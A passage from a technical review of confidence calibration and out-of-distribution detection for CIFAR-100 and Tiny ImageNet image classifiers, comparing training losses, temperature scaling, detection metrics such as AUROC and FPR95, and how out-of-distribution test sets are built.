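where the researcher chooses γ. With γ = 3, an image at p = 0.2 keeps about half its cross-entropy loss (0.82 instead of 1.61), while an image at p = 0.9 keeps a thousandth of it. The network then gains almost nothing by pushing 90% up to 99%. Mukhoti and colleagues recommend γ = 5 for images with p below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest.

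Label smoothing changes the target instead. With a smoothing factor of 0.05 on CIFAR-100, the network should give 95% to the true class and share the remaining 5% among the other 99. It reaches that target when the true class's logit is about 7.5 above the others, so training does not push the logits to grow without limit. Mixup blends the images as well as the labels. An image that is 70% camel photograph and 30% cattle photograph gets a target of 70% camel and 30% cattle, so the targets for many training images are below full confidence.

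Mukhoti and colleagues compared several losses using four networks on CIFAR-100 and one on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 figures below are averages over the four networks. "Brier" means training on the Brier score.

| Training loss | CIFAR-100 ECE, before → after scaling | Tiny ImageNet ECE, before → after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 18.2% → 3.8% | 15.3% → 5.5% |
| Label smoothing | 9.1% → 5.6% | 15.2% → 6.5% |
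| Brier | 6.0% → 3.3% | 4.4% → 4.1% |
| Focal | 5.0% → 2.3% | 1.8% → 1.8% |

On CIFAR-100, focal loss gives a calibration error 13.3 points lower than cross-entropy before temperature scaling, but only 1.5 points lower after it. Fitting a single temperature parameter therefore removes nearly nine tenths of the gap.

Label smoothing does worse than that. It halves the ECE of the unscaled CIFAR-100 networks, but after scaling it is *worse* than cross-entropy on all four of them, and on Tiny ImageNet too. The best temperature for the Tiny ImageNet network was 0.7, and a temperature below 1 raises confidence, so smoothing had made that network underconfident. (It was also the most accurate network in the Tiny ImageNet comparison, with 47.1% error against 49.8% for cross-entropy.)

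The main results don't show whether the remaining 1.5 points is more than variation between training runs, because they give only one score per network and loss. When Vasilev and D'yakonov scored some of the same trained networks on half of the test images, the unscaled CIFAR-100 scores changed by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Papers from 2026 with repeated training runs report variation of a similar size.

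If each score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the average difference over four networks has a standard deviation of 0.7 / √4 = 0.35. An advantage of 1.5 points is about four times that, so focal loss probably does help on CIFAR-100 even after scaling. The size of the benefit is less certain, because it ranged from 0.3 points on ResNet-110 to 3.0 on DenseNet-121. The advantage on Tiny ImageNet is larger, at 3.7 points, but it comes from only one network per loss, and scores on Tiny ImageNet can vary a lot between runs.

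### Ensembles and per-image temperatures

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks of the same design, each trained from a different random start. If one network gives camel 95% and another gives cattle 95%, the average is just under 50% for each, so disagreement lowers confidence. An ensemble of five takes five times as much compute to train and run as one network.

Joy and colleagues tested ensembles alongside their own method, which gives each image its own temperature. This is meant to lower confidence on images the network is likely to get wrong and raise it on the others. A small additional model learns where the features of each class usually lie and measures how typical a new image's features are of every class. A second small network turns those measurements into a temperature. Training both on held-out images takes under a minute for most datasets.

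The single networks were run with several random seeds, but each ensemble was run only once. The scores below are ECE computed with equal-mass bins, and the single networks were trained with cross-entropy.

| Dataset and network | Unscaled | One temperature | Per-image temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 5.70 ± 0.16 | 3.68 ± 0.28 | 2.90 ± 0.47 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet ensemble | 4.21 | 3.55 | 2.66 |
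| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 9.37 ± 0.43 | 3.61 ± 0.26 | 3.32 ± 0.47 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 ensemble | 6.29 | 3.16 | 2.77 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Wide ResNet | 7.53 ± 4.09 | 6.15 ± 2.47 | 5.17 ± 1.32 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Wide ResNet ensemble | 6.19 | 5.06 | 4.41 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 8.93 ± 2.74 | 7.57 ± 1.58 | 4.45 ± 1.78 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 ensemble | 9.00 | 4.43 | 4.17 |

On CIFAR-100, the calibration benefit of an ensemble mostly disappears once the single network is temperature-scaled too. It shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.1 for the Wide ResNet and from 3.1 to 0.5 for ResNet-50. The Tiny ImageNet ensembles keep a larger lead after scaling, but the size of that lead is very uncertain because there is only one ensemble of each kind and the single networks vary so much. Accuracy is the better reason to use an ensemble, since temperature scaling can't improve it. Ensembles raised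 accuracy by two and a half to three points on CIFAR-100 and by about six on Tiny ImageNet.

Per-image temperatures have the lowest score in all eight rows, which would be unlikely if they made no difference. But most of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. For example, the Wide ResNet's gain on Tiny ImageNet is one point, on scores that vary by 1.3 to 2.5. The CIFAR-100 results may also contain an error, because the per-image scores for ResNet-50 are identical to the last digit whether the network was trained with cross-entropy or with the Brier score.

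### Rankings across 117,702 networks

All these comparisons use a few popular designs. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, instead evaluated 117,702 trained networks from NATS-Bench, a public collection for research on automated network design. NATS-Bench holds 39,234 designs, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, a shrunken version of ImageNet. The datasets did not include Tiny ImageNet. They computed 102 measures for these networks, including ECE with 5 to 500 bins, and added 11 vision transformers, a newer kind of network that doesn't rely on convolutions.

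They compared rankings using Kendall's correlation. Most calibration measures gave similar rankings of the networks, and standard ECE's ranking was close to most of the others despite its known faults. The exception was class-wise ECE with equal-mass bins, which correlated negatively with other accepted measures on the ImageNet data. Nixon and colleagues found much weaker agreement between measures, but among ten networks of one design.

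Agreement between datasets was much poorer. A design's calibration on CIFAR-10 was barely related to its calibration on CIFAR-100, even though both contain tiny photographs from the same source. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120 were negatively correlated. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120 agreed better, but the researchers still advise against choosing a design for one dataset based on its calibration on another.

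Their most useful result for reading other papers is that the ranking of networks by ECE before temperature scaling had almost no correlation with the ranking after it. They show this for CIFAR-10 and report similar results for CIFAR-100. Readers therefore can't use a table of unscaled scores to predict which network will be best calibrated after temperature scaling, which takes a fraction of a second.

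Some of that mismatch is probably noise. After scaling, the networks' ECE doubled when the researchers increased the number of bins from 15 to 100, and quintupled with 500. Pure chance error grows with the square root of the number of bins, so it would have increased 2.6-fold and 5.8-fold. The observed increases are close to that, which suggests that chance accounts for much of the ECE left after scaling. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) avoids the unscaled comparison by applying temperature scaling to all nine of its pretrained CIFAR-100 classifiers before ranking them.

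The benchmark results also complicate the 2017 account of what causes miscalibration. On ImageNet16-120, wider networks were worse calibrated, with ECE rising from 3% to 8%. On CIFAR-10, width made only a modest difference, and calibration first got worse and then improved as overall size increased. Among CIFAR-10 networks with over 90% accuracy, the more accurate ones were also better calibrated.

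In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) had already studied recent image models and found no general trend towards poor calibration in newer or more accurate ones. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the differences, so the design itself was a likely cause. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook that reproduces their ImageNet results, quotes their finding that the newest designs remained better calibrated after temperature scaling.

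### Pretrained models and results from 2026

The advantage of transformers does not carry over cleanly to CIFAR-100. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) tests three convolutional networks and two vision transformers, ViT-S and ViT-B, and proposes an adaptive form of temperature scaling called QaTS. These are its CIFAR-100 scores, in per cent:

| Network | Unscaled | One temperature | Best rival method | QaTS |
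|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 7.87 | 4.22 | 1.53 | 1.32 |
| ResNet-50 | 8.62 | 5.90 | 2.90 | 2.86 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.60 | 4.83 | 2.51 | 2.44 |
| ViT-S | 7.98 | 4.31 | 2.73 | 2.56 |
| ViT-B | 10.79 | 6.89 | 2.39 | 2.26 |

The larger transformer is the worst calibrated of the five, before and after scaling. In the same paper's ImageNet results, ViT-S has the lowest unscaled ECE and ViT-B the highest. The 2021 result is therefore more mixed than the claim that transformers are well calibrated.

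Vision-language models have a similar problem after tuning. CLIP, for example, learned to match images with captions, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each class, without training on the dataset's labels. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) notes that earlier studies found CLIP reasonably well calibrated when used this way, but often miscalibrated after fine-tuning. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem with prompt tuning, which adjusts the text but not the model's weights.

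*A-TPT* (2025) reports that tuning CLIP's prompt at test time raised average accuracy from 61.2% to 64.5% and average ECE from 7.0% to 12.1% across datasets of flowers, pets, cars and other subjects. A variant designed for calibration brought ECE back to 7.4% without losing the accuracy. Those datasets don't include CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the effect would be on either.

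In the QaTS results, the best correction methods beat a single temperature by 1.7 to 4.6 points, much more than noise would explain, but QaTS beats its closest rival by only 0.04 to 0.21 points. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) reports error margins of about 0.2 to 0.95 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 to 0.6 on Tiny ImageNet. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.31 for one method on a CIFAR-100 DenseNet-121. A lead of 0.04 points is meaningless beside variation of that size, although finishing first on all five networks is some evidence that QaTS is better.

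Even the large gap may be misleading, because it depends on how well the single temperature did. In the QaTS comparison, it left ResNet-50 with a calibration error of 5.90%, while Guo and colleagues got most of their networks close to 1%. The two papers' results also differ on isotonic regression, an older method that fits a rising step function to the confidences. It did worse than temperature scaling on all five CIFAR-100 networks in the 2017 paper and better on all five in the 2026 paper. The networks in the QaTS comparison may have errors that one number can't correct, or their temperatures may have been poorly fitted, which would make every newer method look better by comparison.

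Differences in training also make papers harder to compare. The unscaled ECE of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 is 17.5% in Mukhoti and colleagues' results, 9.4% in Joy and colleagues' and 8.6% in the QaTS paper. That range is wider than most of the gains reported for any method after scaling. ECE also depends on the amount of training data. In *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), a ResNet trained with ordinary cross-entropy has an ECE of 15.1% with only 5,000 CIFAR-100 images and 28.3% with 2,000. The paper's new loss beats focal loss by 0.7 points with 5,000 images, which is about the size of the variation between runs, and by a more convincing 3.6 points with 2,000.

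Some recent papers have better safeguards. *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) uses five random seeds on CIFAR-100 and reports equal-width, equal-mass and kernel versions of ECE alongside NLL. But repeating training with new seeds doesn't help if the result depends on when training stops. *Socrates Loss* (2026) tracks the validation ECE of a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100 with each of ten loss functions. At epoch 100 the best loss function had an ECE of 2.4%, and another had 8.9%. By epoch 150 the first had risen to 6.6%, and the other had fallen to 2.6%, the lowest of the ten.

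## What counts as out of distribution, and how detection is scored

Calibration scores use only in-distribution images, but a detection score also depends on which images count as out of distribution (OOD). Researchers disagree about how to define OOD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes the definition as "spanning a continuum of interpretations". The definition used determines which flagged images count as correct detections.

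### New classes and new appearances

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define covariate shift as a change in the images x that leaves their relation to the classes y alone:

p_test(x) ≠ p_train(x), but p_test(y | x) = p_train(y | x).

The blurred camel is an example. Semantic shift means that the test classes and the training classes have no member in common:

Y_test ∩ Y_train = ∅.

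A test set of giraffes meets this condition for a CIFAR-100 network.

Semantic shift rarely occurs alone. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that new classes bring new images, so p(x) changes too. If the giraffe photographs also come from a different camera, a detector may flag them for their colours or sharpness rather than for the animal they show.

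In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) test the two shifts separately. They consider datasets like CIFAR poorly suited to defining semantic shift because CIFAR has no explicit taxonomy to show how far a new class is from the known ones. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet's tree of categories, whereas CIFAR-100 has only 20 informal superclasses.

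### Neighbouring tasks

Open-set recognition has the same aim as OOD detection and differs mainly in how researchers build the test. In open-set recognition, they split one dataset by class. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, includes a test that uses half of CIFAR-100's classes for training and the other half as unknowns, and another that splits Tiny ImageNet into 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones. In OOD detection, researchers train on all 100 CIFAR-100 classes and take the unknown images from other datasets.

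Splitting one dataset keeps covariate shift low, but the network learns fewer classes than a standard one. Some OOD methods rely on training with extra images of unknown classes, which open-set researchers avoid. Zhang and colleagues think the two names have done harm because each group develops and compares its methods separately. Wang and colleagues ran methods from both fields on both kinds of test and found that those that did well on one tended to do well on the other.

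Anomaly detection starts from a definition of "normal", and the system does not have to tell the normal classes apart. It may also target covariate shift, as in MVTec-AD, a popular benchmark of industrial product photographs in which the detector must find defects such as scratches. A scratched bottle is still a bottle, so an OOD detector for CIFAR-100, which has a bottle class, should normally accept it. In outlier detection, the whole collection is available from the start, and the task is to find the odd items in it, for example when cleaning a dataset.

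Misclassification detection means identifying the classifier's wrong predictions, even on images from known classes. Suppose a CIFAR-100 network labels a murky image of an otter as a seal. A misclassification detector should flag the image, but an OOD detector should not, because otter is a CIFAR-100 class. Researchers often use low confidence as the signal for both tasks, even though the tasks require opposite results for this image.

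### A formal definition

Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier papers, so they proposed one for OpenOOD v1.5. A distribution D_OOD is out of distribution with respect to D_ID if, for every δ between 0 and 1, there is a region R such that

∬_R p_OOD(x, y) dx dy > δ, and

∬_R p_ID(x, y) dx dy < ε for every ε > 0.

Since δ can be 0.99 or 0.9999, some regions must hold practically all of the OOD distribution. Their share of the ID distribution must be smaller than every positive ε, so it must be zero, which means the two distributions do not overlap.

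The definition applies to whole distributions, so it doesn't directly determine whether a single image is OOD. A test set that is half giraffes and half ordinary CIFAR-100 camels is not OOD, because any region that excludes the camels contains at most half of the set.

Both integrals are over image-label pairs. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a dataset of animals, in which a car image paired with the label "car" has zero density, so cars are OOD. By the same reasoning, a new label is enough to make an image OOD, even if it looks just like familiar ones. In ImageNet, photographs of violas and violins are virtually indistinguishable unless an annotator compares them side by side. Violas would be OOD by definition for a network trained on violins, but a detector receives only the image, so it is unlikely to detect them.

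Using the pair also has the drawback that images of known classes can count as OOD. If the source of CIFAR-100 never produced a heavily blurred photograph, then the pair of a blurred apple and the label "apple" has zero density in the training data too, so a set of blurred apples is OOD. Yet Zhang and colleagues write that a blurry dog is still in-distribution for a classifier trained on dogs. In practice, their benchmark counts an image as OOD if its class is not on the training list.

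### Four images and four rules

Researchers have also used two other rules. The oldest benchmarks counted every image from another dataset as OOD. Some recent papers count an image as ID if the classifier labels it correctly and OOD otherwise. The table applies all four rules to a network trained on CIFAR-100.

| Image | By source | By class | By the formal definition | By the classifier's answer |
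|---|---|---|---|---|
| School bus from Tiny ImageNet | OOD | ID | unclear | ID if it answers "bus" |
| German shepherd from Tiny ImageNet | OOD | OOD | OOD | OOD |
| Blurred apple from CIFAR-100 | unclear | ID | unclear | ID if it answers "apple" |
| Handwritten digit | OOD | OOD | OOD | OOD |

**The school bus.** CIFAR-100 has a bus class, so "bus" is a correct answer. A detector would have to separate CIFAR buses from ImageNet buses to satisfy the source rule. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, likewise call distinguishing CIFAR dogs from ImageNet dogs an impractical goal. The formal definition doesn't settle whether the image is out of distribution, because it doesn't specify how fine the labels should be. The image-label pair is new if the label is "school bus", but if the label is "bus", the answer depends on whether CIFAR-100's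 source produces pictures like this one.

A photograph of a German shepherd is out of distribution for a network trained on CIFAR-100. The dataset has a wolf class but no dog class, so any label the network assigns will be wrong. The same photograph would be in distribution for a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has a dog class.

Whether a German shepherd is out of distribution for a network trained on CIFAR-100 depends on what the network has learned to call a wolf. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang et al.) describes a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles. It may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably an unusual member of a known class. The paper therefore interprets each class as broadly as possible while keeping it distinct from the others. If CIFAR-100 had no fox class, it would be unclear whether "wolf" covered all canines. Because it does have one,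 "wolf" can't be read that broadly, and the German shepherd remains a new class.

A blurred CIFAR-100 photograph of an apple is ID by class however strong the blur, but that label is hard to defend once nobody can tell what the picture shows. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that covariate shift can make the classification task ill-posed even when the list of classes hasn't changed, and that such images should be flagged. The source rule doesn't settle the case, because it is unclear whether an altered copy of a CIFAR-100 photograph counts as part of CIFAR-100.

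All four rules agree on the handwritten digit, but it is a weak test. It differs from CIFAR-100's photographs in appearance as well as class, so a detector could flag it for its plain background and pen strokes without being able to recognise new classes.

### New classes only, or anything the classifier may get wrong?

Much of the disagreement comes down to what a detector is for. *ImageNet-OOD* calls the two main positions new-class detection and failure detection.

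Supporters of new-class detection want classifiers to cope with changes in appearance. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that treating altered images of known classes as OOD contradicts machine learning's basic goal of generalising beyond the training data. Zhang and colleagues add that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call an oddly lit dog unknown. If the detector flags that dog, the system will probably withhold a correct answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) notes that researchers design networks and alter training images so that predictions stay the same under such changes.

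Supporters of failure detection argue for it on safety grounds. According to *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022), the essential goal is to find images on which the model can't give a reliable prediction. Standard scoring works against this goal because it penalises a detector for giving low scores to familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 misclassifies many CIFAR-100 images, and a detector is penalised for ranking any of them below an unfamiliar image.

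Some positions fall in between. Under the broader definition in Yang, Zhou and colleagues' survey, a detector should find images to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". For most image classifiers this means images of new classes, but for a medical classifier it may mean any scan that differs from the training data, because a wrong answer can do serious harm. According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), some studies count all covariate-shifted images as ID, others count them all as OOD, and more recent ones divide them, in one case by whether the model's prediction is correct.

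The class rule makes detectors easier to compare because an image keeps the same status whichever network is tested. In failure detection, the OOD images differ from network to network, and a more accurate network has fewer of them, so scores from two networks are hard to compare. But anyone deciding whether to act on a classifier's answer needs to know about failures, including those on familiar classes.

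The choice can change which methods look worthwhile. *ImageNet-OOD* cites several studies of failure detection that found recent detectors no better than plain confidence. Most work still focuses on new classes; *COOkeD* (2025), for example, treats covariate-shifted images as ID. A high score on a standard CIFAR-100 benchmark is therefore evidence that a method detects new classes, but it may be a poor guide to how well the method catches errors on blurred or murky images of known classes.

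### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Researchers divide unfamiliar test sets into near-OOD sets, which resemble the training images, and far-OOD sets, which plainly don't. In the 2022 version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues define near-OOD sets as having only semantic shift, while far-OOD sets also have obvious covariate shift. They count Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD for CIFAR-100, although it fits this definition only approximately because its pictures come from a different source.

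For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues sort OOD datasets into near and far groups by content. Near-OOD images show specific objects, as CIFAR images do, and far-OOD images show digits, textures or scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that the researchers found sorting by content ambiguous, so they used detector performance instead and put the harder datasets in the near group.

Sorting by content doesn't establish whether the near sets are harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues expected far-OOD images to be easier, but for their CIFAR-100 networks, plain confidence had an AUROC of 80.3% on the near sets and 77.8% on the far sets (higher is better). Sorting by measured difficulty makes the near sets harder by definition, but the grouping then depends on which detectors the researchers tried, and results from a new kind of detector might group the sets differently.

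### From a score to a decision

In symbols, a detector with unfamiliarity score S(x) and threshold λ follows this rule:

flag x as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ, and accept it as ID otherwise.

The simplest score is one minus the classifier's confidence. Other formulas, such as the energy score, use the logits or the network's internal features.

Take four familiar images with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and three unfamiliar ones with confidences of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. From most to least confident, the order is

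0.9 (ID), 0.8 (ID), **0.7 (OOD)**, 0.6 (ID), 0.5 (ID), **0.4 (OOD)**, **0.3 (OOD)**.

If the detector flags every image scoring below 0.55, it catches two of the three unfamiliar images and raises one false alarm. If it flags only those below 0.35, it raises no false alarms but misses two unfamiliar images. No threshold classifies all seven correctly, because the unfamiliar image at 0.7 scores higher than two familiar ones.

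Zhang and colleagues define the formal objective as minimising "open space risk". If a detector accepts a share *a* of the ID images and a share *b* of the OOD images, the risk is b / (a + b). With the cut at 0.55, the risk is 0.33 / (0.75 + 0.33), or about 31%. But a detector that accepts only the image at 0.9 has a risk of zero, even though it rejects three of the four ID images. In practice, researchers use measures that count both accepted OOD images and rejected ID images.

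### AUROC

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, a researcher moves the threshold from one extreme to the other and plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each step. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID image gets a higher confidence than a random OOD image:

AUROC = (number of ID–OOD pairs in the right order) / (number of ID–OOD pairs).

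The example has 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. The familiar images at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all three unfamiliar ones, which gives six pairs in the right order. Those at 0.6 and 0.5 each score higher than two, which gives four more. The AUROC is 10/12, or 83%. A tie counts as half a pair, so a detector that gives every image the same score gets 50%, the same as guessing.

The AUROC depends only on how the confidences rank the images. Squaring every confidence would leave it at 83%, but would make a well-calibrated network poorly calibrated. Temperature scaling can change the ranking, so it can raise or lower the AUROC.

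AUROC also doesn't depend on how many images of each kind the test includes. If the example had ten copies of every unfamiliar image, 100 of the 120 pairs would be in the right order, which is still 83%.

### AUPR

The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) depends on the mix of positive and negative images. Recall is the share of positive images that the detector finds, and precision is the share of images it labels positive that are actually positive. A common way to compute the area is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each positive image.

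If ID images are the positives, the precisions at the four ID images are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/5, which average 89%. If OOD images are the positives, the ranking starts from the least confident image, and the precisions at the three OOD images are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, which average 87%. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports both versions as AUPR-In and AUPR-Out.

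With ten copies of each unfamiliar image, AUPR-In falls from 89% to 63%, although the detector and its AUROC are unchanged. Test sets can differ in size like this. The CIFAR-100 benchmark in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* has 5,640 unfamiliar texture images and 33,773 unfamiliar scenes, so AUPRs on these two sets are not comparable.

### Two meanings of FPR95

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Unlike AUROC, it describes a detector at one threshold. Its meaning depends on which images count as positive, and papers differ on this.

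The meaning of FPR95 depends on which images a paper counts as positive. Liang and colleagues, who introduced the ODIN detector, count in-distribution (ID) images as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images, and FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) images that it also accepts. The 2022 OpenOOD paper uses the same convention. In the OpenOOD v1.5 paper, Zhang and colleagues instead count OOD images as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of OOD images, and FPR95 is the share of ID images that it flags by mistake.

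| | ID images positive (ODIN) | OOD images positive (OpenOOD v1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | accepts 95% of ID images | flags 95% of OOD images |
| FPR95 | share of OOD images accepted | share of ID images flagged |
| In the example | 1 of 3, or 33% | 2 of 4, or 50% |

With so few images, a true positive rate of at least 95% requires identifying every positive. If the familiar images are the positives, the detector has to accept everything scoring 0.5 or higher. That includes the unfamiliar image at 0.7, one of three, so FPR95 is 33%. If the unfamiliar images are the positives, the detector has to flag everything scoring 0.7 or lower. That includes the familiar images at 0.6 and 0.5, two of four, so FPR95 is 50%. Neither figure can be calculated from the other, so readers need to check which convention each paper uses before comparing their FPR95 results.

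AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive. Swapping the positive class also reverses the score, from confidence to unfamiliarity, so the pairs in which the ID image has the higher confidence are the same pairs in which the OOD image has the higher unfamiliarity. Ten of the 12 pairs are ordered correctly either way.

The ODIN convention is closer to how a developer would set up a detector in practice. The developer needs only familiar images, which they already have, to find the threshold that accepts 95% of them. Finding the threshold that flags 95% of unfamiliar images would require a representative sample of such images, which is seldom available.

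FPR95 can also look much worse than AUROC. Liang and colleagues tested plain confidence with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, using shrunken Tiny ImageNet images as the out-of-distribution images. The AUROC was 70.4%, well above chance, but the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-100 images also accepted 82.2% of the Tiny ImageNet images, which is the FPR95.

None of these measures depends on whether the accepted images get the right label. A network could confidently label every camel as cattle without losing any AUROC. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* therefore also reports a correct classification rate, the share of familiar images that the system both accepts and labels correctly when it also accepts a fixed share of unfamiliar images, such as 10%.

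## How the out-of-distribution test sets are built

To test an out-of-distribution detector for a CIFAR-100 network, researchers need images from outside the classes it was trained on. Most take them from another dataset. They can also hold back some of CIFAR-100's own classes during training, or generate images of pure noise. Corrupted test sets instead contain damaged photographs of the classes the network has learned.

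### Borrowing another dataset

When Liang and colleagues tested their ODIN detector in 2017, they trained networks on all 100 CIFAR-100 classes and used the dataset's 10,000 test images as the in-distribution set. Tiny ImageNet's 10,000 test images were one source of out-of-distribution images. These images had no labels, but labels weren't needed because every Tiny ImageNet image counted as out-of-distribution.

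Liang and colleagues reduced Tiny ImageNet images from 64 by 64 pixels to CIFAR's 32 by 32 in two ways, cropping and resizing. Cropping takes a random 32-by-32 patch, which keeps the fine detail but loses three quarters of the scene. A crop of a school bus might show only one wheel and some yellow paint. Resizing shrinks the whole picture, so the entire bus would still be visible, but in less detail.

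They did the same with LSUN, a collection of scene photographs with 10,000 test images in ten categories. They also shrank all 8,925 images in iSUN, another scene collection. Two sets of random noise brought the total to seven out-of-distribution test sets.

Cropping and resizing produce noticeably different tests from the same photographs. Liang and colleagues measured the distance between each set and CIFAR-100 with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of images within each set to their similarity across the two sets:

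MMD² = mean k(v, v′) + mean k(w, w′) − 2 × mean k(v, w)

Here v and v′ are two images from one set, w and w′ are two from the other, and k is a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and approaches 0 for very different ones. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three terms cancel on average. The cropped sets tended to be farther from CIFAR-100 than the resized ones, probably because a crop shows only a small part of a scene. A results table that lists only "Tiny ImageNet" therefore omits an important detail, whether the images were cropped or resized.

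ODIN also has two settings to tune, a temperature and the size of a small change to the image's pixels. Liang and colleagues tried 10 temperatures and 21 sizes, or 210 combinations. For each unfamiliar set, they held out 1,000 images, chose the combination with the lowest FPR95 on those images, and scored the detector on the rest. No image served for both tuning and scoring, but the tuning images came from the same source as the scored ones and had the same processing. The detector therefore had a separate adjustment for each kind of unfamiliar image, which a developer could not make for images nobody had anticipated. (Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning set seemed to make little difference.)

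Researchers can still get ready-made copies of these test sets. PyTorch-OOD, a software library for detection research, uses the cropped and resized versions of both Tiny ImageNet and LSUN in its CIFAR-100 example. Zhang and colleagues left the resized versions out of OpenOOD v1.5 because shrinking had left obvious artifacts.

### The OpenOOD benchmark for CIFAR-100

OpenOOD v1.5 also takes its out-of-distribution (OOD) images from other datasets, but it checks them for classes that also appear in the training data and reserves some for tuning. It adds two near-OOD sets and four far-OOD sets to the CIFAR-100 test images.

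| Purpose | Source | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, for tuning | CIFAR-100 test set | 1,000 |
| Familiar, for scoring | CIFAR-100 test set | 9,000 |
| Unfamiliar, for tuning | 20 Tiny ImageNet classes | 1,000 |
| Near-OOD | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 |
| Near-OOD | Tiny ImageNet, without the tuning classes or overlap | about 6,500 |
| Far-OOD | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 |
| Far-OOD | SVHN (house numbers) | 26,032 |
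| Far-OOD | Textures (47 kinds of surface) | 5,640 |
| Far-OOD | Places365 (scenes), without overlap | 33,773 or 35,195 |

The sizes of the MNIST, SVHN and Textures sets come from *OpenCIL* (2024), a benchmark that follows OpenOOD but tests networks that learn their classes in stages. The 10,000 CIFAR-10 images are that dataset's full test set. The Tiny ImageNet and Places365 figures depend on how many overlapping images OpenOOD removes, which its papers do not make clear.

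CIFAR-10 is the most tightly controlled of the six out-of-distribution sets. It shares no classes with CIFAR-100, as *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) notes, and both datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images. To do well, a detector therefore has to distinguish between classes, such as CIFAR-10's dogs and CIFAR-100's wolves, rather than rely only on differences in source or image size.

Zhang and colleagues average the AUROC over the datasets in each group, giving each dataset equal weight. Textures therefore counts as much as SVHN, which has nearly five times as many images, and CIFAR-10 makes up half of the near-OOD score. In the 2022 version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues used FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, instead of SVHN in the far-OOD group, so far-OOD averages from the two versions are not comparable.

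### How many Tiny ImageNet images overlap with CIFAR-100?

Tiny ImageNet's school buses are not out-of-distribution for a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a bus class. For *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang and colleagues searched for such overlaps in two stages. They first matched whole classes, pairing, for example, six Tiny ImageNet dog breeds with CIFAR-10's dog class and three kinds of cat with its cat class. They then checked photographs from unrelated classes by hand for objects that belong to a CIFAR class. Their benchmark counts the matching images as in-distribution, so a detector has to accept them, while OpenOOD deletes them.

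They found 1,207 matching images for CIFAR-10 and 2,502 for CIFAR-100, and the 2022 version of OpenOOD uses both figures. The v1.5 paper gives only one figure for overlap with "CIFAR", 1,203, in its description of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, and then says the CIFAR-100 benchmark is similar. Park and colleagues give 1,203 for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The figure of 1,203 most likely applies only to CIFAR-10, since it is four short of the earlier count for that dataset. An independent comparison supports a much larger number for CIFAR-100. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compared CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet using WordNet identifiers and removed 42 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes. At 50 images per class, that is 2,100 images, which is closer to 2,502 than to 1,203. *OpenCIL* keeps 7,498 Tiny ImageNet images for its CIFAR-100 benchmark,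 which is 10,000 minus 2,502.

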